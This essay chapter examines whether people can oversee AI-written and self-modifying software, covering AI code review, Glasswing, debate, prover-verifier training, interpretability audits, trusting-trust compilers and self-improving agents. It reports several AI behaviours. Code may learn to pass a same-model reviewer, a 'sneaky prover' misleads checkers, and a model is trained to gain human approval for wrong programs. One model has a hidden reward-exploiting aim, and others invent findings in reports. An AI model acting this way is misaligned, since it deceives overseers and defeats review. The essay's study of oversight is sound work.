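| Who made the suggestion | Suggestions | Adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25,673 | about 14,500 | 56.5% |
| AI agents | 88,011 | about 14,600 | 16.6% |
| People, about defects only | 616 | about 330 | 53.7% |
| AI agents, about defects only | 33,019 | about 5,500 | 16.7% |

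AI agents contributed about as many adopted suggestions as people did, but authors rejected or ignored about 73,000 other suggestions from agents, compared with 11,000 from people. The figures for defects understate how useful people were, because human reviewers often describe a problem in words and leave the author to fix it. Authors may also have ignored some good suggestions or fixed the problem another way.

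More than 95% of the AI agents' comments pointed out a defect or proposed an improvement. But when people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" A question like this can reveal that nobody had a good reason for a change. At the bank, someone who asked why the nightly routine puts the largest withdrawals first might have discovered the extra fees.

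Two other studies try to measure whether AI reviews are good enough overall. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) looked at code changes written by AI agents. Projects merged 45% of the changes that only automatic reviewers had commented on, and 68% of those that only people had commented on. The lower rate might mean that the automatic reviews were poor, but maintainers may also have chosen to review the changes they already wanted.

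In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed changes. Decisions were often faster when AI agents took part, but most combinations of people and AI had more warning signs of poor review than people alone. One such sign is the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. A tool that reviews every change will always trigger it, however good its reviews are. The study did not count the bugs that reviewers missed, which would be the most useful measure.

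### An hour to agree with a comment

OpenAI has an AI review every change to its internal code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how they trained the reviewer, which is part of the company's coding agent, Codex. They deliberately let it miss some faults so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. In their view, a comment is worth making if this sum is positive:

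P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the bank would lose three hours to a fault, a comment takes an hour to check, and a false alarm wastes another half hour. If the comment has an even chance of being right, checking it saves the bank 0.5 × 3 − 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 hours on average. If only one comment in six is right, the bank loses almost an hour per comment on average. But if the bank would lose 40 hours to the fault, even the one-in-six comments save an average of more than five hours each. A reviewer looking for disastrous faults should therefore accept many false alarms.

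AI code review is limited by people's ability to check the comments, and checking can take a lot of work. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that several times she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found that Codex was right only after an hour of close work. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to grade the comments found them hard to judge, she said, because they hadn't written the code. A less patient author might have dismissed the same comments and left the faults in place.

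OpenAI's engineers changed their code after 53% of the AI's comments on human-written changes and 46% of its comments on those written entirely by Codex. These rates look much better than the 16.6% in open-source projects, but they include any change an engineer made in response, not just adoption of the AI's own code. OpenAI also sells the tool.

An AI that was given the whole codebase and could run the code found more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms than an AI that saw only the changed lines. Such an AI also has an advantage over a team whose members each know one module. An AI that had read all of the bank's code might connect the sorting with the fees before any customer complained.

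### Finding out why a system has failed

An engineer repairing a failing system may not know which of a thousand programs to look at. In 2025, Junjielong Xu and colleagues published OpenRCA, which tests whether AI can work this out. It contains 335 failures from three large business systems, with 68 gigabytes of logs, measurements and traces. For each failure, the AI has to identify some combination of when it began, which component caused it, and why. Claude 3.5 did best, solving 11.3% of the failures with an agent designed for the task. In ITBench, a set of tests that IBM published the same year, agents resolved 13.8% of the incidents.

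Those models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what AI can do at the end of 2026. They suggest that diagnosis was harder than programming for the models of the time, which already solved about half the tasks in a well-known set of real software repairs.

Some companies try to catch such failures before release. Datadog makes software for monitoring computer systems. Its engineers use Codex to look for ways a change could affect connected systems, according to OpenAI. Older tools that apply fixed rules often miss these effects.

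A diagnosis can be much easier to check than to find. If an AI's diagnosis is that the dollar disappeared because both cash machines read the balance before either wrote to it, an engineer can run the deposits in that order in a simulator and see whether the balance comes out at $201. That doesn't prove that this is what happened, but it rules out explanations that merely sound right. An AI's account of how Amazon's queue of expired leases kept itself full would be harder to test, because the engineer would have to recreate the load as well as the order of events.

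### Thirty-eight thousand possible flaws

If AI finds faults faster than people can deal with them, the work piles up further along. This has happened in Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives security researchers access to its models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic has itself used a model called Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its Anthropic (2026) dashboard gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

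| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers have answered | 3,635 |
| Flaws patched | 629 |

The rows don't form a simple sequence because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside check. Some maintainers had asked for all the reports.

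VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a less favourable count. VulnCheck, which sells data about security flaws, counted flaws by their status in Anthropic's public ledger. By that measure, 217 were marked fixed, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis, explains that the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whatever its status in the ledger. The share of reported flaws with a fix is therefore about 12% using the figure of 629 and 4% using VulnCheck's count.

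Most of the reported flaws remain open by both counts. Between early September and early November, the total number of findings rose by 11,813, while the number marked fixed rose by 15. Some of the gap should close, since patches take time. But Anthropic calls human checking "the rate limiting step", and in May it blamed the "human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches" (quoted in CyberScoop).

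This supports the sceptic's claim that a human limit remains at the end, though that limit is mostly time. The outside firms confirm a flaw by reproducing it, for instance by feeding the program an input that makes it crash. They don't need to understand the whole program to do this, and twice as many people could check about twice as many flaws. The sceptic, however, had in mind a system that no number of people could understand.

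Deciding whether a flaw matters takes more knowledge of the program and how people use it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he judged that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor, and he hadn't yet decided on the other nine. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked. But curl is only one project, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the firms' figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Cornelißen mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

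Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws. Someone checks each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 findings. He is describing his own project, but the comparison suggests that better evidence can save maintainers some work. The checking takes someone's time, so he finds far fewer flaws than Anthropic does.

AI could also write the patches. In Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, researchers at 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing something else. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers chose hard cases, and both models now have stronger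 successors. Still, a maintainer who receives such a patch has to understand the flaw well enough to notice the route the patch leaves open. When Claude fixed bugs to prove that 123 libraries couldn't crash, the proof checker did the job of detecting incomplete fixes.

### When the same model writes and reviews

Companies can also avoid the delay by taking people out of the process. An OpenAI team that builds software almost entirely with Codex has agents review one another's changes until all the agents approve. OpenAI writes that "humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to." So the sceptic was wrong to assume that the process always ends with a person. Working this way keeps people's limits from delaying the code, but it also means people know less about what goes into it.

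When AI agents review AI-written code, the reviewer is often the agent that wrote it. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 changes that AI agents had both written and reviewed. In 84% of them, the same product did both. Different products can run on the same model, so the share written and reviewed by the same model may be higher.

This matters because a second opinion helps much less if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI misses 20% of faults. If each further review were independent, two would miss 4% and three would miss 0.8%. But suppose half of the missed faults are of a kind that this model never notices, and it misses one in nine of the rest by chance:

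| Reviews by the same model | Faults missed if reviews are independent | Faults missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

After the second review, further ones achieve almost nothing.

Independent work by people has the same weakness, though usually to a lesser degree than in the table. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote a program from the same specification. On a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two AI models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.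 Using a competitor's model as the reviewer should therefore help, but less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

Codex uses one model to both write and review code. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on known bugs, and it found fewer of them in Codex's code than in human-written code. They think the reviewer is still about equally useful on both, judging by how often its comments lead to changes. But an earlier AI reviewer found the bugs on their list, and people confirmed each one. The list would omit any kind of bug that both generations of the model overlook, so the test can't measure these shared blind spots, which matter most.

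Trębacz also warned that the writing model might learn to produce faulty code that passes review. Neither copy would have to plan this. If training rewards code that passes review, it will favour faults that the reviewer doesn't detect.

### Arguments for a weaker judge

A reviewer who can't tell whether an AI is right might do better with two AIs that disagree. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. Each AI argues for a different answer and tries to expose the other's mistakes, and a person who knows less than either AI decides which one won.

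Suppose one AI claims that none of the million steps in a record sent money to an outside account. It splits this claim into ten, each about 100,000 steps, and its opponent picks the one it believes is false. The first AI then splits that claim into ten, and so on. After six rounds, they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can look up. The judge has read 60 short claims and one step. If the opponent knows where the bad step is, it can lead the judge to it, whereas 3,000 random checks would find it only 0.3% of the time.

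Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides in a debate argue perfectly, a judge with little time can settle any question that a computer with limited memory could answer, even if the computer would need far longer than the judge has.

The argument depends on the opponent knowing where the mistake is. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can exploit this by dividing a false claim so that neither side can tell which part is wrong. In their example, an opponent that has to guess in each of six rounds finds the bad step one time in a million. Two copies of a model with a shared blind spot would have a similar problem, since neither would challenge the false claim.

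Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in 2025. One AI breaks the claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, without needing to find the mistake. Their proof works for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny differences in those estimates. Nobody knows how many arguments about real software meet that condition.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who used weaker AI models as judges, also found in 2024 that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked.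 On other tasks, such as mathematics, debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

Reviewing a huge program resembles the task with the story. The reviewer can read any line but not all of them, and a tool can easily confirm that a quoted line is in the code. A dispute about a race condition may be harder to judge, because accurate quotes don't show what order the lines can run in.

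A related method trains an AI to write answers that are easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used school mathematics problems to train a strong model in two roles. As a "helpful prover" it wrote correct solutions, and as a "sneaky prover" it wrote wrong ones that looked right. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. Over several rounds of training, the helpful solutions became easier for the verifier to check, and people with little time also judged them more accurately.

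Training the strong model only to get correct answers made its solutions harder to follow, and people made almost twice as many mistakes in judging them. Training it for clarity improved its accuracy only about half as much.

The method needs problems with known answers, so that the trainers can tell which solutions are wrong. If they reward whatever human judges approve, the result can be worse than no training. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tried this with programming problems in 2024. Their model hardly got better at solving them, but the share of its wrong programs that people accepted rose from about 30% to 48%. Kirchner's sneaky prover also became better at misleading people during training, so anyone who uses the method has to be sure whether the finished model will play the helpful or the sneaky role.

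### Hours of work on a single prompt

Explaining code is of limited use when the system is a neural network, because its behaviour depends on learned numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers do. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps its Claude model took to reach an answer. When Claude added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. So even an AI's honest account of how it reached an answer may describe a different method from the one it used.

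Anthropic said that understanding a trace took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captured only part of the computation. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The company's first search for break-ins by its models covered about 141,000 transcripts. If each had been a single short prompt that took three hours to trace, one person working full time would have needed about 200 years.

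AI had already taken over a simpler part of this work. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons, or basic units, in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict when the neuron would be active, and the researchers scored the explanation by comparing the prediction with the neuron's real activity. Nobody had to read the explanations to score them. Only about 1,000 explanations, or roughly one in 300, scored well, which may be because many neurons have no simple role to describe.

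By July 2025, Anthropic had built agents that could carry out a whole investigation. It tested one on a model it had trained with the hidden aim of exploiting known quirks of the AI systems that score answers during training. Three of four human teams had found this aim in an earlier exercise. The agent, which could question the model and examine its internal features, found it in 13% of its attempts. When Anthropic ran many investigations at once and had another agent combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Agents built on stronger models would presumably do better now.

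If an agent reports that it has found a model's hidden aim, a person can check the report without repeating the investigation. For example, one of the quirks was that the scoring systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so someone who suspects the model of exploiting this can ask it for a few recipes and see whether they contain chocolate. But if the agent reports that it found no hidden aim, the person has no similar test to run and must decide how much to trust an agent that missed the aim in most of its attempts.

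## What is lost when a program changes its own code

A review, test or proof applies to the version of a program that somebody checked. If the program later changes itself, people who rely on the check need to know whether it still holds. The sceptic's fourth premise was that self-modification makes a system harder to read. How much harder depends on how the program changes itself and whether anyone can look at the new code before it runs.

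### Four ways to change a program

A running program's instructions sit in memory with the balances and other data it works on, and the program can overwrite an instruction just as it overwrites a balance. Paltsev writes in *Self modifying code in Linux kernel* that the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, does this a lot, partly for speed and partly to help with debugging, close security holes and work around hardware faults. For example, the kernel can keep a do-nothing instruction where a rarely needed check would go, and replace it with a jump to the check when someone turns the check on. Paltsev, who has worked on this feature, warns that rewriting code makes the system more complex.

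Programs can also generate new instructions. A web page's JavaScript reaches the browser as text, and the browser translates the parts that run often into machine code while the page is open. Other programs load new parts from files or edit their own source code (the text that programmers write) and restart.

| What the program does | Example | Can a reviewer read the new code before it runs? |
|---|---|---|
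| Overwrites its own instructions | The Linux kernel turns a check on | Yes, if someone has listed the possible replacements |
| Generates instructions while it runs | A browser translates JavaScript | Seldom, though the reviewer can read the JavaScript and the translator |
| Loads a new part | An accounting program adds a plug-in | Yes, if it loads only files that someone has approved |
| Edits its source code and restarts | An AI agent rewrites one of its tools | Yes, if the restart waits for the review |

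Some programs change themselves to keep people from reading them. *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code* (2019) mentions packed and encrypted programs, which hide their main part in compressed or scrambled form and restore it in memory when they start. Companies do this to protect their products from copying, and criminals do it to get malware past virus scanners. A reviewer who opens the file finds a short unpacking routine and a large block of unreadable data.

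### A fixed program that can run any other

There is a good theoretical objection to the fourth premise. Reiter (1972) pointed out in *On Self-Modifying Programs* that self-modification doesn't let programs compute anything that fixed programs can't. A fixed program can run a self-modifying one if it is an interpreter, a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out one by one. Suppose the bank stores its deposit routine as a list in an interpreter's memory. When the routine changes one of its instructions, the interpreter changes an entry in the list, just as it might change a balance. The interpreter's own code stays the same, however often the routine rewrites itself.

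The theory of ordinary programs still applies to self-modifying systems. Rice's theorem, for instance, limits the checking of both equally. But a reviewer who reads only the interpreter learns almost nothing about what the system will do, as with reading the code that runs a neural network. Using an interpreter only moves what needs reviewing from the code to the data.

Reiter also showed how to remove self-modification from a program whose possible changes all appear in its text. The method makes a separate copy of an instruction for each combination of changes that could be in force when the program reaches it. With 30 instructions that each have two versions, there can be 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations, so the resulting program may be too long to read. A shorter alternative keeps both versions of each changeable instruction and adds a switch to choose between them, but the reviewer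 then has to work out how the switches are set.

The method fails if the program can add instructions without limit. In Reiter's example, a program tests a condition repeatedly and adds another copy of an instruction each time the condition is true. Once the condition is false, the program runs all the copies. The fixed flowcharts he studied cannot do this, because they have no memory to keep a count. An ordinary program could count the tests and repeat the instruction that many times, so the example is consistent with the argument about interpreters.

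### Different code for different inputs

In practice, the main loss is that the code a reviewer has read may not be the code that runs. In 2010, Magnus Myreen, a computer scientist then at Cambridge, built a small example, which he describes in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*. His compiler translates a toy language of eight instructions into machine code, and one version translates each part of a program only when a run first needs it. Wherever the toy program might jump to a new part, the compiler first writes a call to itself. When a run reaches that call, the compiler translates the new part and overwrites the call with a direct jump.

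One of Myreen's toy programs finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction. The compiler writes machine code for the subtraction only if the numbers differ, because the program stops at once when they are equal. Two reviewers who inspected the memory, one after each kind of run, would therefore find different machine code, although both versions came from the same seven instructions.

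That does no harm here, because every version gives the right answer. But suppose the bank's software switches after 1,000 deposits to the faster routine that keeps its own copy of the balance. A tester who restarts the software before each test and makes 50 deposits will never run the routine that loses money. Ordinary programs also depend on their history, through stored data and settings, but when the code changes too, a reviewer can't use the original text to list the histories worth testing.

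Many tools have difficulty with programs that change their own code. Some debugging tools insert snippets of their own code into a program to catch faults such as race conditions. Maebe and De Bosschere (2003), in *Instrumenting self-modifying code*, explain that such a tool has to detect each change the program makes to itself and adapt its snippets. Other tools first map which instructions can follow which. According to *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code*, no such map is available for a program that can rewrite its instructions.

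Even the contents of memory may not match what is running. Processors keep copies of recent instructions in a small, fast store called a cache. In Myreen's processor model, a program that overwrites an instruction in memory can still run the old copy from the cache, unless it first clears the cache with a certain kind of jump.

### Treating code as data

A proof about a program usually assumes that its code never changes, so a change to the code can leave the proof with nothing to apply to. In 2007, Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg showed how to do without that assumption by treating code as ordinary data in memory. In the bank example, one step of a conventional proof might be:

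If the balance is 200, then after the instruction at location 7 the balance is 201.

With code treated as data, the same step becomes:

If the balance is 200 and location 7 contains "add 1", after the instruction at location 7 runs, the balance is 201 and location 7 still contains "add 1".

An instruction that overwrites location 7 has its own statement, which gives the location's new contents. The proof then has to show which instruction is in location 7 each time a run reaches it.

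Some of what reviewers have established about a program can remain valid after it changes its own code. Cai and colleagues used separation logic, in which each proof lists the parts of memory it depends on. If a change affects only location 7, every proof that doesn't mention location 7 is still valid, and people or tools have to redo only the rest.

However, these proofs are longer and need more detail. Whoever writes one has to specify the code that each statement relies on and show that nothing else overwrites that code. Cai and colleagues proved properties of a series of small programs, some of which generated code as they ran. Myreen notes that their work leaves out the cache and doesn't guarantee that a program finishes, and calls their method very labour-intensive for larger programs.

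Myreen's own proofs cover the cache and show that the compiler finishes whenever the toy program does. The proof and related code took 1,231 lines for the compiler version that translates everything before the run, and 2,550 for the version that translates on demand. Generating code during the run therefore roughly doubled the work, even for a language with only eight instructions. Both versions ran on a single thread, so the proofs didn't have to cover one thread overwriting code while another was running it.

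Progress has been slow since then. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (Touili and Ye, 2019) extended model checking to self-modifying programs, and the accompanying tool detected malware that nine well-known virus scanners had missed. In *Smocq*, Buzzetti (2026) still found few ways to prove that self-modifying programs are safe. He presented a detailed proof for a toy program but only a sketch for a realistic hot patcher, which repairs other programs while they run. AI might speed up progress, since it has already made long proofs about ordinary code much easier to produce.

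Even with AI, people still have to say what changes are allowed. Myreen could do this in one sentence, because every piece of generated code had to be a correct translation of the toy program. Nobody can describe in advance all the code that an AI might write to improve itself. People could still require that every change come with a proof that the new code obeys certain rules, and have a fixed checker reject any change without one. George Necula proposed this method, called proof-carrying code, in 1997 for programs from untrusted suppliers. The reviewer would then have to understand the rules and the checker, but not the changes. That would answer the fourth premise for any property people can state exactly, such as never sending money to an unapproved account.

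### A quarter of the system

For everything else, people have to keep up with the changes by reading. A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows how quickly they can fall behind. Each day, the system rewrites a random fraction c of its code, and nobody understands the new code at first. Reviewers then study code they don't yet understand and master an amount equal to a fraction r of the whole system. If they understood a share u yesterday, today they understand:

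u − c × u + r

Let u be the share of the code that reviewers understand, c the fraction the system rewrites each day, and r the fraction reviewers read each day. The share stops changing when the daily loss, c × u, equals the daily gain, r. If r is smaller than c, the share settles at r/c. Suppose the system has a million lines. Three people who each read 200 lines an hour for eight hours a day can cover about 5,000 lines a day, so r is 0.5%. If the system rewrites 20,000 lines a day, c is 2%, and the reviewers end up understanding 0.5/2, or 25%, of the code.

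They reach that level within months, even if they understood everything at the start:

| Days since they understood everything | Share they understand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 30 | 66% |
| 90 | 37% |
| 180 | 27% |
| In the long run | 25% |

Reviewers who understand 25% of the routines can answer fewer than 25% of the questions. If a question involves four routines from different parts of the system, the chance that the reviewers understand all four is 0.25⁴, or one in 256.

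Digital signatures would help if the system ran only code that a reviewer had signed. A signature shows who approved a change and that nobody has altered it since. If reviewers signed only what they understood, they would always understand the whole system, but it could change only a quarter as fast. The backlog of unsigned changes would grow by 15,000 lines a day, and reviewers would probably be pressed to sign changes without reading them.

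Another option is to freeze part of the code. If reviewers master 100,000 lines that the system can't change, and the system rewrites 2% of the rest each day, they end up understanding 35% of the whole. Even a modest gain can be useful because the reviewers can choose which lines to freeze. If those lines include the only code that can move money, the reviewers can answer many of the questions they care about most. For this to work, the rest of the system must be unable to bypass or alter the frozen code.

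Releasing the same changes in monthly batches hardly helps. Reviewers see only the final version of a line that the system rewrites several times in a month, but each release still replaces about 45% of the code. The share of code the reviewers understand falls to 18% after a release and climbs to 33% before the next, averaging about 25.5%. Changing less code would help more, since the share would settle at 50% if the system rewrote 1% a day instead of 2%.

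The model is too pessimistic in some ways. Real changes tend to cluster in a few parts of a program, and a rewritten routine is easier to learn if it resembles the old one. But the model also assumes that reviewers still understand every unchanged line, which is too optimistic because a change to one thread can introduce a race condition with another thread whose code hasn't changed.

### A compiler that kept a secret

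Signing and freezing source code protects people only if the source determines what the computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, gave a famous reason to doubt that it does. People often write a compiler in the language it translates, so each version compiles the next.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives a harmless example. Programmers wanted the compiler for the language C to accept "\v" as a name for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. They put the number 11 in the compiler's source and built it once. After that, they could replace the 11 with "\v", because the compiler they had just built already translated "\v" to 11. Every later version uses the right number, although the number no longer appears in the source.

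A hidden fault can survive in the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that when it translated Unix's login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. A second alteration made it add both alterations whenever it translated the compiler itself. He could then remove them from the source, and each new compiler would still contain them. Thompson concluded that reading source code can't protect people from code they have reason to distrust, and added that faults hidden at lower levels, such as in the hardware, would be even harder to find.

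The compiler doesn't rewrite itself while it runs, but the reviewer's problem is similar, because the text they read isn't a full account of what runs. David Wheeler worked out a reply called diverse double-compiling. The method that Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, presents uses a second compiler from an independent source to check the suspect one:

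1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler.
2. Use the program this produces to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler's machine code.

The program from step 1 will look different from the suspect compiler, since two compilers rarely translate anything identically. But it should do the same job, so in step 2 it should produce exactly what an unaltered copy of the suspect compiler would produce. If the suspect compiler contains a hidden alteration, the comparison in step 3 will show a difference.

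The method requires that the compiler always give the same output for the same input and that people know how the suspect version was built. The independent compiler can be slow, but it mustn't contain the same hidden alteration. Similarly, a second AI reviewer helps only if it doesn't miss the same problems as the first.

A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source, so reading the source is worthwhile again, though the source could still be harmful. The check would be harder if a system could rewrite its compiler along with the rest of its code, so people would need to keep an independent compiler where the system couldn't reach it.

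### Reading machine code without the source

When no trustworthy source exists, reviewers have to work from the machine code. Compiling a program removes its comments and much of the structure that helped the programmers manage its complexity (Brown, Mulder and Mulder, 2024, *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion*). Reviewers have to reconstruct these, usually by guessing what a piece of code does and then looking for evidence. A decompiler helps by turning machine code back into something like source code, but it can't recover the programmers' reasons, and it often has to invent variable names.

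Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, asked 24 experts and 24 novices to understand two small programs using a decompiler, without running them. The original source code had 427 and 461 lines. The experts spent a little over an hour on each program and averaged 5.4 and 4.2 out of 8 for their explanations, missing about a third to a half of what the graders were looking for. The novices took slightly longer and averaged 3.8 and 2.5.

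Each participant could use an AI assistant for one of the two programs. With its help, novices gained points nearly twice as fast and about as fast as experts, but the experts improved little. The assistants named functions correctly more often than people did only when the functions used well-known methods, such as a standard form of encryption.

More recent AI models can do the whole task themselves. In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), Doria, De Rosa and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine models. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood both about as well as the ten best people did. The models took about 11 minutes per program, while those people took 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. The leading companies' models didn't do significantly better when given the original source code instead of decompiled code. The test was small, but it suggests that missing source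 code may be much less of an obstacle for AI than for people.

The six other models did worse. In 17 runs a model scored zero, and in 12 of those it had barely looked at the program before writing a full report with invented findings. Someone who couldn't read machine code might not have noticed that the findings were invented.

Larger programs are also a problem because the successful models read widely and kept what they had read in their working text, which has a maximum length. Doria and colleagues examined 4,000 real programs and found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the type of program, exceeded a limit of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), even in decompiled form. An AI can read such a program in parts, but it has to choose which parts to look at together.

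Neither experiment included a program that changes itself. Basque and colleagues excluded self-modifying code because they wanted tasks that people could do by reading alone, and such code requires running the program or using automatic analysis. A reviewer could pause a self-modifying system and save a copy of its memory, and that copy would be a fixed program like the ones in these experiments. An AI that can read a small program in 11 minutes could repeat this after every change. But each copy contains only the code in memory at that moment, so it won't include a routine that the system generated and erased last week or one that it generates next week.

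## AI agents that rewrite themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber took the idea behind proof-carrying code much further, with a self-modifying program that finds the proofs itself. The self-rewriting agents researchers have built recently mostly rely on tests instead.

### Rewriting only after a proof

The machine that Schmidhuber (2003) describes in *Gödel Machines* starts with two parts. One does the useful work, such as running a bank's accounts, and need not do it well. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements. The designers supply axioms, statements that the searcher may take as true. The axioms describe what each instruction does to the machine's memory, what the designers know about the outside world, the machine's own starting program, and what counts as success. Success is normally the total reward the machine can expect from now until it stops:

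utility = expected value of (reward at this step + reward at the next + … + reward at the last)

The machine then works like this:

1. The searcher writes a candidate program that would change some or all of the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof that running the candidate now would give a higher utility than leaving the code alone.
3. If it finds one, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace anything, including the searcher.
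4. If not, the search goes on.

An agent that leaves its code alone for now can keep searching and may find a better change later. So a proof that changing the code now is better than leaving it alone also proves that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, given the axioms and the definition of utility.

Those two conditions matter. Suppose the bank's software earns one point for each deposit it handles, and the designers forgot to subtract points for wrong balances. The faster deposit routine that sometimes loses a dollar would then count as an improvement, and the machine might well prove that it is one.

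Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. He thinks this shouldn't worry people, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But programmers make useful changes every day without proving anything, by trying them out and seeing whether they work.

### What Löb's theorem rules out

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty. Suppose version 1 of the bank's software takes an action only if it can prove that the action loses no money. It could hand over to a faster version 2, which follows the same rule and uses the same logic. But version 1 can't check all of version 2's actions in advance, because version 2 will encounter situations that nobody has foreseen. Version 1 therefore needs a guarantee that any action this logic proves safe really is safe.

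A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Call the logic T. Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T can prove P anyway. One way to see why uses Gödel's result that no consistent logic of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Add "P is false" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged logic can now prove that T doesn't prove P.
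3. If T doesn't prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. So the enlarged logic has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged logic must be inconsistent.
5. Since adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

Now let P be the false statement "emptying every account loses no money". The general guarantee would cover P too, so T would have to prove P. A reliable logic doesn't prove false statements, so version 1 can't give the guarantee, even though version 2 reasons exactly as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. An agent would be "tiling" itself if it could approve successors like itself, and those successors could do the same. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* presents the problem as trusting those successors to keep similar goals.

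A stronger logic can prove that a weaker one is sound. If version 1 of a program uses a logic T plus the axiom "whatever T proves is true", it can approve a version 2 that uses only T. But each replacement has one fewer axiom of this kind, so software that starts with ten can be replaced only ten times this way.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle, but thought they had only partly solved the underlying problem. Some later work replaces certainty with probability. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that, in the long run, comes to trust its own later estimates, but it is far too slow to use. Other results depend on what an agent knows about its future choices. An unsigned working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, shows that an error in this knowledge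 carries over to the result without growing. But the error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, which the note doesn't guarantee.

The obstacle matters less for human oversight than it might seem, because it limits what a system can prove about a successor from within its own logic. People who trust a proof checker already believe that what it proves is true, and they can apply that belief to version 2 as easily as to version 1. They can also keep the checker fixed and let the system rewrite everything else, as in proof-carrying code. The obstacle would matter more if people also let the system approve new checkers.

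### Eighty rounds of trial and error

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that nobody can prove in practice that a typical change to an AI agent will help. A new tool for running tests, for example, might help one model and hinder another. Their system therefore makes the change and measures the result instead of requiring proof first.

It starts with one coding agent, written in Python. Each round has five steps:

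1. The system picks an agent from an archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but it can pick any of them.
2. That agent goes through the logs of its earlier test tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
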